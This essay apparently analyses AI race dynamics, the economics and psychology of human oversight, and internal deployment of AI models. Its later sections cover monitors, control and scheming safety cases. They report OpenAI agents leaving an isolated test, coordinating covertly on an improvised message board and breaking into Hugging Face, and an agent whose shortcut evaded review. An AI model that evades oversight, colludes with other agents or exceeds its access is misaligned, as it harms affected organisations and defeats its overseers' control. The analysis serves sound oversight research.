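People may not behave like players in a model. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired volunteers from an online recruitment platform, and each volunteer played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at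 the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and tied players split the prize.

Unsafe moves also earned players more right away. Against a Safe rival, a player earned 2.4 units for Unsafe and 1 for Safe. Against an Unsafe rival, the player earned 2 for Unsafe and 0.6 for Safe. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. So a winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

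Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected a person's general taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. The difference between the 60% and 90% groups was almost exactly zero, and participants often played Unsafe even at 90%.

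The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that participants weren't behaving as the original model predicted. It differed from the other two groups by a small to moderate amount, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. According to a figure caption, there was more Unsafe play at the higher risks, but the main regressions tend to show less.

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions, so they looked for other patterns. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern is that people followed their rivals. For a player who had just played Safe and was at an average position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival's last move was Unsafe. The association was weaker in the type of analysis they had registered, where it narrowly missed the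 usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less robust. Among players who had played Safe against a Safe rival, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was significant in one version of the main analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). By contrast, among players who had just played Unsafe, those ahead were estimated to be more likely to play Unsafe again. Players who opened with an Unsafe move also tended to play Unsafe later, though this association weakened once the analysis included the rival's moves and the state of the race.

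These results can't show that more competition causes more risk-taking, because everyone had one rival and played for the same prize. To test the effect of competition, researchers would have to vary the number of rivals or the size of the prize, or let some people play alone. Unsafe paid 1.4 units more in every round whatever the rival did, so many people might have chosen it even without a rival. A player who copies a rival's Unsafe move may be afraid of losing, but may also be retaliating or taking the move as a hint about how to play.

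Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that the level of competition was constant in their game, and they warn against reading the patterns as cause and effect. Their results still count against the idea that only reckless people develop AI recklessly, because players' taste for gambling was a very weak predictor of who would play Unsafe.

### Which precautions would a race remove?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every unit of safety slows development by the same amount. In practice, some checks slow work more than others. Approving every small code change causes more delay than signing off a long training run. A company in a close race therefore has a strong reason to drop the reviewer who approves each change and little reason to drop an auditor who samples finished work, even if the reviewer catches more problems.

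A company could cut human checks without reducing safety if it replaced slow reviewers with automated monitors that worked as well. It could also keep every reviewer and still reduce safety, for example by moving computing power from alignment research to training.

Even if labs keep all their checks, racing can raise the danger by giving people less time to keep up with AI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, fixes each lab's safety effort and lets the labs choose only how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, while a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend it to 69 months. The rule would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75%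 to about 4%, because safety researchers would have more time to learn before the most dangerous systems arrived. These figures are illustrative, and Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rather than estimating it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as the company's staff produce more code with AI. That gives Anthropic a reason to reduce human review, but a company with no rivals would also want faster and cheaper research. Showing that competition in particular leads companies to cut human checks would require evidence that they do so sooner when a rival gets close, and nobody has published such a comparison.

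### Promises that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies allow them to relax their own requirements in response to competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of the same period, if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, reasoning that this would add little to the risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

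The reasoning is sound for a single company. If a dangerous model is already available to everyone, a second one adds less danger than the first. But each company can apply the same reasoning to the others, so one careless developer could lead all of them to loosen their rules. OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than its rival limits how far this could go, but a company can keep that promise and still become much less careful. Both clauses cover safeguards in general and do not single out human review. They show that the companies anticipated the pressure described in the race models, but not whether any company has given in to it.

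In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that it could pause development alone at once, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause because it would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. It expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to take part, and Anthropic thinks hidden training runs are far harder to detect than missile silos. The companies would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it, and who decides.

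This is a convenient conclusion for a company that would lose money by pausing, but Gan's model partly supports it. When only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. Slowing down alone still helps, though, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that can credibly commit to caution may lead its competitors to slow down too. Anthropic's article doesn't analyse whether rivals would respond like this, which depends on how they compete.

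### The calls to slow down in 2026

In late July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, as The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that progress might soon have to slow, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

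Calls to slow AI development became more urgent in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the legislators behind three state AI safety laws asked the labs to agree on a joint framework for pacing. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower gains in capability and for government regulation. His company was meanwhile improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an analysis by the evaluator METR that KSL reported.

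The answers to Amodei varied a good deal:

- OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace the frontier. But according to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, he argued, like Nvidia's Jensen Huang, that companies would do this safely on their own.
- Huang rejected a slowdown. Speaking at the same conference as Amodei, he told companies to run as fast as they could, and said that they should simply hold back products until they were sure of their safety (Antena 3, in *Război între Anthropic și Nvidia pe tema AI*, relays the exchange from The Guardian).
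- Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed deliberate pacing, but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of companies, as The Indian Express reported in *The AI safety debate*.
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed an industry-wide slowdown and said that companies already had strong incentives to make their systems safe. He pointed out that Meta had delayed an AI agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do likewise.
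- President Donald Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and said that slowing down would only help China.

Some investors and executives suspected the largest companies of wanting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. That suspicion is reasonable, but a company can also want common rules because, as in the race models, a cautious company no longer falls behind if the rules bind everyone. A company's public support for rules is consistent with either motive.

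After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI also postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and tightened controls on its research environments, according to the Indian Express. It did this before Amodei's essay and without an agreement with its rivals. This pause and Meta's delay show that a lab can sometimes slow down alone. But OpenAI's pause was temporary and followed a public embarrassment, and Meta's delay concerned a single product. A company might find it much harder to slow down for years over a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

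On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four layers: internal controls on what models can do, an internal team to test those controls, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. Gan notes that the accord sets no limit on speed. Gan finds that in the model it would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster.

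The accord calls for more human oversight of one kind. Anthropic also committed to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and OpenAI then matched that commitment. The companies promised these checks despite their rivalry, and Anthropic's promise may have encouraged OpenAI's. But auditors and board committees can do their work without delaying research. None of the four layers, as reported, requires a person to approve what an AI agent does inside the company, which is the kind of check that slows a company most in a race.

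## Why does human checking become costly, and what happens to the people who do it?

Even a company with no rivals can save money by dropping a worthwhile check if other people bear most of the harm, as in the earlier example of the review team. Suppose that checking one piece of AI work costs $20 and would always catch an error that has a 2% chance of occurring and does $5,000 of harm. The check is worth making because it prevents $100 of expected harm. But a company that bears only 10% of the harm saves $20 by skipping the check and loses $10 on average. In this example, the company saves money by keeping the check only if it bears more than 20% of the harm.

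The company would pay for the check once it bore more than 20% of the harm, because 20% of $100 is what the check costs. That threshold moves if the check or the AI changes:

- If the check catches only half the errors, it prevents $50 of harm, and the company has to bear more than 40% before the check pays.
- If a better tool cuts the cost of checking to $8, the threshold falls to 8%, and a company that bears 10% will check without any outside pressure.
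- If AI improves until the chance of an error is 0.3%, the expected harm is $15, and the check is no longer worth $20 to anyone.

In the last case, nothing is lost when the company stops checking. The worry is about checks that are still worth making but no company wants to pay for.

### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI is driving the cost of doing a task towards zero, while the cost of verifying the result still depends on human time and experience.

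Their core model ranks all tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. For task *i*,

cost to automate = *i* / *K*

where *K* combines computing power with the knowledge that AI can draw on. The cost to verify is

cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

Here *w* is the checker's wage, *S* is their stock of experience, and *t* is the time until the outcome is known. For a coding mistake that stops a program from compiling, *t* is a few milliseconds, and for a venture capital investment it is years. Catalini and colleagues count the wait as a cost because whoever signs off on the work stays responsible until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

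A company automates a task if doing so costs less than the wage. It can afford to check the task if checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it is willing to pay for safety. In the opening example that budget is $10, the company's own expected loss. The two conditions divide work into four zones:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: AI does the work and people check it | Runaway Risk Zone: AI does the work and nobody checks it properly |
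| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: people do work that others can check | Pure Tacit Zone: people do work that is hard for anyone to check |

The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to check. The *verifiable share* is the share that are both. If 60 out of 100 tasks are cheap to automate, 50 are affordable to check, and 40 are both, the gap is 10 percentage points. But 20 tasks are in the Runaway Risk Zone, because they are cheap to automate and too expensive to check. The gap is smaller because it subtracts the ten tasks that people could afford to check but AI can't yet do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the risk comes from the unchecked tasks rather than from the gap itself.

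Some of their results follow from these definitions by simple algebra. With enough computing power, AI can do every task for less than a person's wage, but the verifiable share can never exceed the share of tasks that people can afford to check. If people can afford to check only half of all tasks, half will go unchecked once AI does everything.

Other parts of the argument are assumptions. In the formulas, computing power lowers the cost of automating but not the cost of checking, which makes it easy for the gap to grow. Catalini and colleagues also take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and they assume that companies automate whatever is cheap to automate, even if nobody can afford to check it. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute this last assumption, because they expect companies to hold back from automating work they can't control. When Catalini and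 colleagues write that the gap is "structurally destined to widen", they are describing what happens if checking doesn't improve fast enough.

They expect companies to go ahead anyway for the reason given in the opening example. In an extension of the model, many companies choose how much to spend on verification, and each bears only part of the harm it causes. All of them spend less than would be best for society, and their spending falls to zero as their share of the harm does. Part of the benefit of checking also goes to other companies, which can use the tools and safety knowledge it produces. No company in this extension is trying to get ahead of another. However, a company is willing to pay more for checks when it runs more agents, because it has more to lose.

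### Fewer people who can check

The cost to verify depends on experience, and in the model people gain experience only by doing tasks or by practising them. It also fades at a constant rate *d*. If people spend a share *T* of their time doing the kind of work that AI can learn and a share *P* on deliberate practice, their experience settles at

*S* = (*T* + *P*) / *d*

Suppose people spend half their time on such work and none on practice, and experience fades by 10% a year. Then *S* is 5. With a wage of 100 and a wait of 10, a check costs 200. If AI takes over enough of the work that people spend only 30% of their time on it, *S* falls to 3 and the same check costs 333, which is more than a company with a budget of 300 can afford. If people then spend 10% of their time on practice, *S* rises to 4 and the cost falls to 250, so the company can afford the check again.

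Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop, because beginners usually learn a profession by doing its routine work. They cite evidence that demand for entry-level workers is falling in occupations exposed to AI. That is consistent with the loop, but a shortage of experts would take years to appear.

The result also depends on two assumptions in the model. The first is that checking teaches people nothing, so a junior who spends all day finding mistakes in AI-written contracts learns no more about contracts than someone who never looks at one. That seems too pessimistic. The second is that wages are fixed. Elsewhere in the paper, Catalini and colleagues suggest that experts' pay may rise faster than their efficiency. If it does, more experienced checkers cost more per check, and losing experience would no longer raise the cost of checking in the formula. It could still make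 the checks worse, which the formula doesn't measure.

Beginners may also learn from the AI itself. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied doctors learning to perform colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. Those who trained with an AI system that points out possible growths did better on quality measures in their later examinations than those who trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so the result is far from conclusive, but it is the opposite of what the Missing Junior Loop would suggest.

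Catalini and colleagues also expect experts to speed up their own replacement. When a lawyer corrects an AI-drafted contract or a programmer reviews AI-written code, the corrections become training data. The expert earns a wage for this work while making it cheaper to automate later. Refusing doesn't help much, because another expert will probably accept the job. They call this the Codifier's Curse and treat it as an extension of their core model.

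It is less clear that this harms oversight, because an AI that learns what the expert knows should also make fewer of the mistakes the expert used to catch. The danger is that AI learns only the common cases, companies stop employing the experts, and nobody is left who can recognise the rare ones.

### Does skill fade when people stop using it?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of four Polish centres that began using AI detection in some examinations in late 2021. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The share of these unaided examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell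 from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it.

That is a large drop in three months, but the study was observational, and the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured. Zhou points out that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what doctors find. The average number of adenomas found per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but this difference was not statistically significant.

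A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
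|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before, but the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher odds.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If so, the loss of skill may be temporary for doctors who stop using AI. But people who oversee AI usually work alongside it every day, as the Polish doctors did. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from AI while they had it. They may have paid it little attention and so never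 come to depend on it.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a journal comment on that study, calls this result a reassuring signal. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

AI may still benefit patients even if it weakens doctors' unaided skill. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. But oversight depends on whether the person checking can find what the AI missed, and the overall detection rate doesn't measure that.

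### When people trust the machine too much

People can keep their skills and still fail to use them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper about pathologists, describes a strict way to measure this bias by counting how often people who were right at first switch to the machine's wrong answer. This excludes cases where they would have been wrong anyway.

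*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to reach the right decision, but wrong advice made them less accurate than with no advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the medical evidence, reports that people reading mammograms also became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice misled even doctors who had been taught how AI works and where it fails.

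Automation bias gets worse when checking takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. So when checking takes more work, oversight can weaken both because the company pays for fewer checks and because the people who still make them are more tempted to accept what they see. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports mixed evidence on time pressure, with some studies finding that people rely on automation more when they are short of time and others finding that they rely on it less.

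Less human checking doesn't necessarily lead to worse results. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 women. In the standard group, two people read each mammogram. In the other, AI supported the reading, which cut the human workload by 44%. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 5.0 in the standard group. The researchers then counted the cancers that appeared between screening rounds, some of which screening had probably missed, and found 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. This follow-up makes the result convincing, because screening programmes learn about many of their mistakes within a few years, when the missed cancers are diagnosed. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

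People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In a trial of diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, doctors with access to it scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%.

Doctors in ordinary practice may be more independent than those in experiments designed to mislead them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, in which a statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This suggests the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show how often they would have caught a wrong assessment.

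### Checking an agent's work

An AI agent's work on a long task is harder to check than a mark on an X-ray. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested 36 people who oversaw coding agents. They took the job seriously, running tests and inspecting the output. But some of the code had silent defects, and they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed those defects. Sometimes they misread the evidence they had. Their ability to detect defects varied a lot from task to task, but their confidence stayed about the same.

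A company that counted tests run or outputs inspected would therefore have thought these people were overseeing the agents well. Asking them how sure they felt wouldn't have corrected that impression either.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh describe their fieldwork at a computational biology lab that was testing how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method is to calculate each fly's average speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the results were accurate enough to pass. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they retraced how the agent had reached its answer.

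Reviewing an agent's work takes a lot of time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that was asked which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the full 7,230-word log would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

An expert can sometimes find a much faster check. In another task at the lab, an agent had to work out when a fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher plotted the movement of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if the lines don't alternate, something is wrong. The check takes a few seconds, but only somebody who knows how flies walk would think of it. Catalini and colleagues' formula includes this effect of experience. The plot would still miss some errors. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others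 from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot looks normal.

These cases come from one lab whose job was to look for failures, so they don't show how common such errors are. Researchers who only wanted the result might well have accepted the numbers from the single fly.

Passi and Singh conclude that people need adequate knowledge of a system, a view of what it is doing, and control over it before their intervention can do much good. The builders of the systems they observed put most of their effort into tools for intervention, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, because these are easier to build than a clear account of what an agent has done. Passi and Singh warn that the person overseeing the agent may then take the blame for failures that person had no real chance to prevent. They also argue that very reliable agents can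 be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI damages the abilities it requires. Constant requests for permission lead to careless approvals. Over time, as people hand over more of the work, they also exercise judgement less often and lose track of what the system is doing. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. Automation leaves people with only the rare and difficult cases, and also deprives them of the practice they need to handle those cases.

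Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop that would be a clear example of endogenous erosion, though they don't show it happening in a deployed system. Companies often train AI on human approval. A tired reviewer tends to approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, so training rewards the AI for producing more of them. Those plans are harder to examine critically, which makes the next reviewer's approval an even weaker check. This could happen without anyone intending it.

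The evidence for their slogan is also less direct than it sounds. Much of it concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people whose job is to check AI. They say that the user of an agent now has both roles, which is often true. But a professional auditor who never delegates to an agent might not lose skill in the same way. They also put fatigue and loss of skill under one heading, although people recover from fatigue much faster. A reviewer who is tired after two hours of approvals can recover over lunch, which isn't long enough to regain skill lost over two years without writing code.

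Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. There is some evidence of adaptation, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's measurements of how people use its agents, in which experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to be moving from approving every step to monitoring, which might be a better use of their attention, although more frequent interruptions don't show that they interrupt at the right moments.

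Many of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose are practical:

- Reviewers can write down their own judgement before they see the AI's.
- They can regularly do some of the work without AI, to keep their skills.
- Employers can rotate them between tasks and enforce breaks.
- Employers can make sure that the reviewer is not somebody who benefits when the work is approved.
- Employers can plant known errors in the AI's output and see whether reviewers catch them.

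Planted errors are especially useful because they directly measure the quality of a check, unlike the approval rate or the reviewer's confidence. But nearly all of these remedies take paid time, so a company that skips a $20 check because it bears too little of the harm is unlikely to pay for a more thorough one.

### What could make checking cheaper

Catalini and colleagues don't think the decline of checking is inevitable, and their model includes ways to reverse it. Some work is much easier to check than to produce. For example, a person can confirm a mathematical proof without knowing how the AI found it. Better monitoring, records of which data and tools an agent used, and anything else that reveals errors sooner also make checking easier. Simulations can give people the practice that routine work used to provide. Catalini and colleagues see a limit to this, because if people can simulate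 a task perfectly, AI can learn it from the simulation too.

Companies can also have AI check other AI's work, which costs very little. Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may have the same blind spots, a problem that *If AI does the checking, is oversight lost or kept?* discusses.

Better tools for human reviewers have had mixed results so far. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies, one of which tested a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. Faster checking is still useful, since a company is more likely to pay for it, but the extra confidence is a problem because better accuracy didn't justify it.

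Companies can also sell reliability, and Catalini and colleagues expect some to compete by guaranteeing results and paying when their agents fail. In the opening example, suppose that customers bear half of the $5,000 of harm and the company promises to cover their losses. Its share of the harm rises from 10% to 60%, above the 20% at which the check pays for itself, so the company now has a financial reason to check. The guarantee also helps customers who can't judge the work themselves, because a careless company would lose money by offering it.

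Catalini and colleagues expect this market to develop where failure is costly for the company, and how costly it is depends partly on the law. A guarantee to customers also doesn't cover other people who are harmed. And when a company uses AI agents for its own research, there is no customer to ask for a guarantee.

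## Which checks apply when a company uses its own AI before release?

Many checks on an AI system depend on people outside the company that built it. When a hospital buys an AI system to draft patient notes, it can test the system first and require an audit in the contract. A regulator may have to approve the system, doctors complain when the notes are wrong, and journalists can try it. When a company is the only user of its own system, none of these people see it.

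*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism rests on checks that begin at release, so it matters how long models stay unreleased. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. An Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. A company can use a long delay for safety work, as OpenAI did with a voice generator that it held back for more than a year. But a company may never release some models, and then customers and their regulators have no chance to check them.

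In April 2025, Stix and colleagues forecast that companies would keep more of their best models to themselves. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable staff these companies have, so a model that can do their work may be worth more to the company if it is used internally than if it is sold. A company that is ahead may also not want its rivals to use its best model. Stix and colleagues acknowledge finding little public evidence of how companies use their own models.

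Safeguards may be weaker when a company uses a model internally. Before a release, a company has commercial reasons to make a model safe, because an unsafe product damages its reputation and a reliable one is more useful to customers. These reasons are weaker when the only users are its own staff. Safeguards can also make a model less capable, and researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with every request. A model that helps to build its successor may need access to code, computing power and training data that the company would never give to a customer's model. Each extra permission makes the model more useful but also harder to oversee.

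### The checks that remain

Several checks still apply inside the company:

- Staff can notice strange behaviour and raise the alarm or, if managers ignore them, go public.
- The company can limit who may use a model and which systems the model can reach.
- People, or other AI systems, can monitor what the model does.
- Committees and boards can review the risks. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses models and their safeguards and advises the company's leaders, while a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety practices.
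- Outside evaluators can examine a model if the company invites them.
- A few new laws mention internal use.

Managers can weaken most of these checks without asking anyone outside the company, and even outside evaluation depends on their consent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust against countermeasures. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and had no right to veto the report. But each company could redact its own non-public information, and could withdraw silently at any point before approving the report's release. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its judgement. It sometimes left out unflattering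 claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

State laws require little of companies that use their own AI before release. Transformer's July 2026 article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. The largest developers must also report on these risks to the state, normally every three months. But the law sets no minimum standard for the reports or the safety practices they describe. A single adviser in the state's emergency office reviews the reports, which the public doesn't see, and the state can't use them to make a company change anything. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has nearly identical wording on internal use. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will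 check whether a company follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is adequate.

Other laws might reach further, depending on how courts read them. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 laws and bills in the United States and the European Union and found that most use "deploy" broadly enough to include a company's own use. They argue that the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment because it applies to systems a company puts into service "for own use". But the definition they quote mentions AI systems, not general-purpose models, and the duty to report serious incidents falls on providers of general-purpose models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, that duty begins only once a model is on the market. If so, it would not cover a research model a company never sells.

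### Permission before use in other industries

Companies in other industries also handle dangerous products before they sell them. Stix and colleagues looked at what US regulators require at this stage.

| Product | What a developer must do before selling it |
|---|---|
| Dangerous germs and toxins, such as the Ebola virus | Register with the health department before possessing any, submit plans for security, biosafety and accidents, and pass a security risk assessment |
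| New chemicals, in small quantities for research | Assess the health risks and warn everyone who may come into contact with the chemical |
| New chemicals, in test marketing | Show the Environmental Protection Agency that there is no unreasonable risk, and state the maximum quantity and number of people exposed |
| New pesticides, in tests | Get a permit from the same agency, based partly on earlier tests of toxicity |

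A laboratory that keeps the Ebola virus must register even if it doesn't sell any. The virus is dangerous as soon as somebody has it, and Stix and colleagues think the same may be true of a highly capable AI model. But none of the three state laws that Transformer describes requires an AI company to get a permit before using a model internally.

The table shows that rules on use before sale can work, but it doesn't show that every dangerous industry has them. Stix and colleagues reviewed a wider range of industries, including drugs and experimental aircraft, then concentrated on cases where harm could spread quickly and be hard to undo, and where regulators already oversee use before sale. The row on research chemicals gives some support to the current treatment of AI. A chemical company that experiments with small quantities assesses the risks itself, warns its staff and needs no permit,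 which is roughly what a careful AI company does today. A stricter rule makes sense if a model can harm people outside the building, as the Ebola virus can.

Stix and colleagues propose milder remedies than the comparison suggests. They want companies to test models for deceptive behaviour before using them internally, write rules on who may use them, and set up a team and a board to supervise that use. Companies would also share the results with selected staff and government agencies, and draw up emergency plans with governments. The companies would run this system themselves and have to act only when a model crossed a set warning threshold.

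### Do AI systems get the oversight that employees get?

An AI company could reply that it already knows how to deal with insiders who might do harm, because any employee could be one. Google DeepMind made this argument in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) for deploying its model Gemini 2.5 Pro internally. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI with bad aims under comparable oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people to cause severe harm.

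*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepMind had asserted this comparison without showing that it holds. DeepMind labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples" but supplied little more than a short paragraph. The comparison works only if ordinary oversight has actually prevented severe harm by insiders, companies watch AI at least as closely as they watch staff, and AI resembles people in the ways that matter for oversight.

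DeepMind itself listed reasons for doubt. Companies may trust AI more than they trust people, or watch it less to save money, and AI can work much faster and on a larger scale. Barrett and colleagues add that AI failures are more likely to be correlated, so many copies could go wrong in the same way at once. They also point out that DeepMind never specified what its "default oversight" consists of in practice.

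None of this shows that DeepMind's oversight is weak or that severe harm is likely, and Barrett and colleagues don't claim it does. A company can watch an AI agent far more closely than it can watch an employee, but this helps only if the company does it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had AI monitors for its agents but was not running them where it turned out to need them most.

### Who was watching at OpenAI?

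In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research network. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it give this sequence of events:

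- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents that should have been working separately were exchanging information. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.
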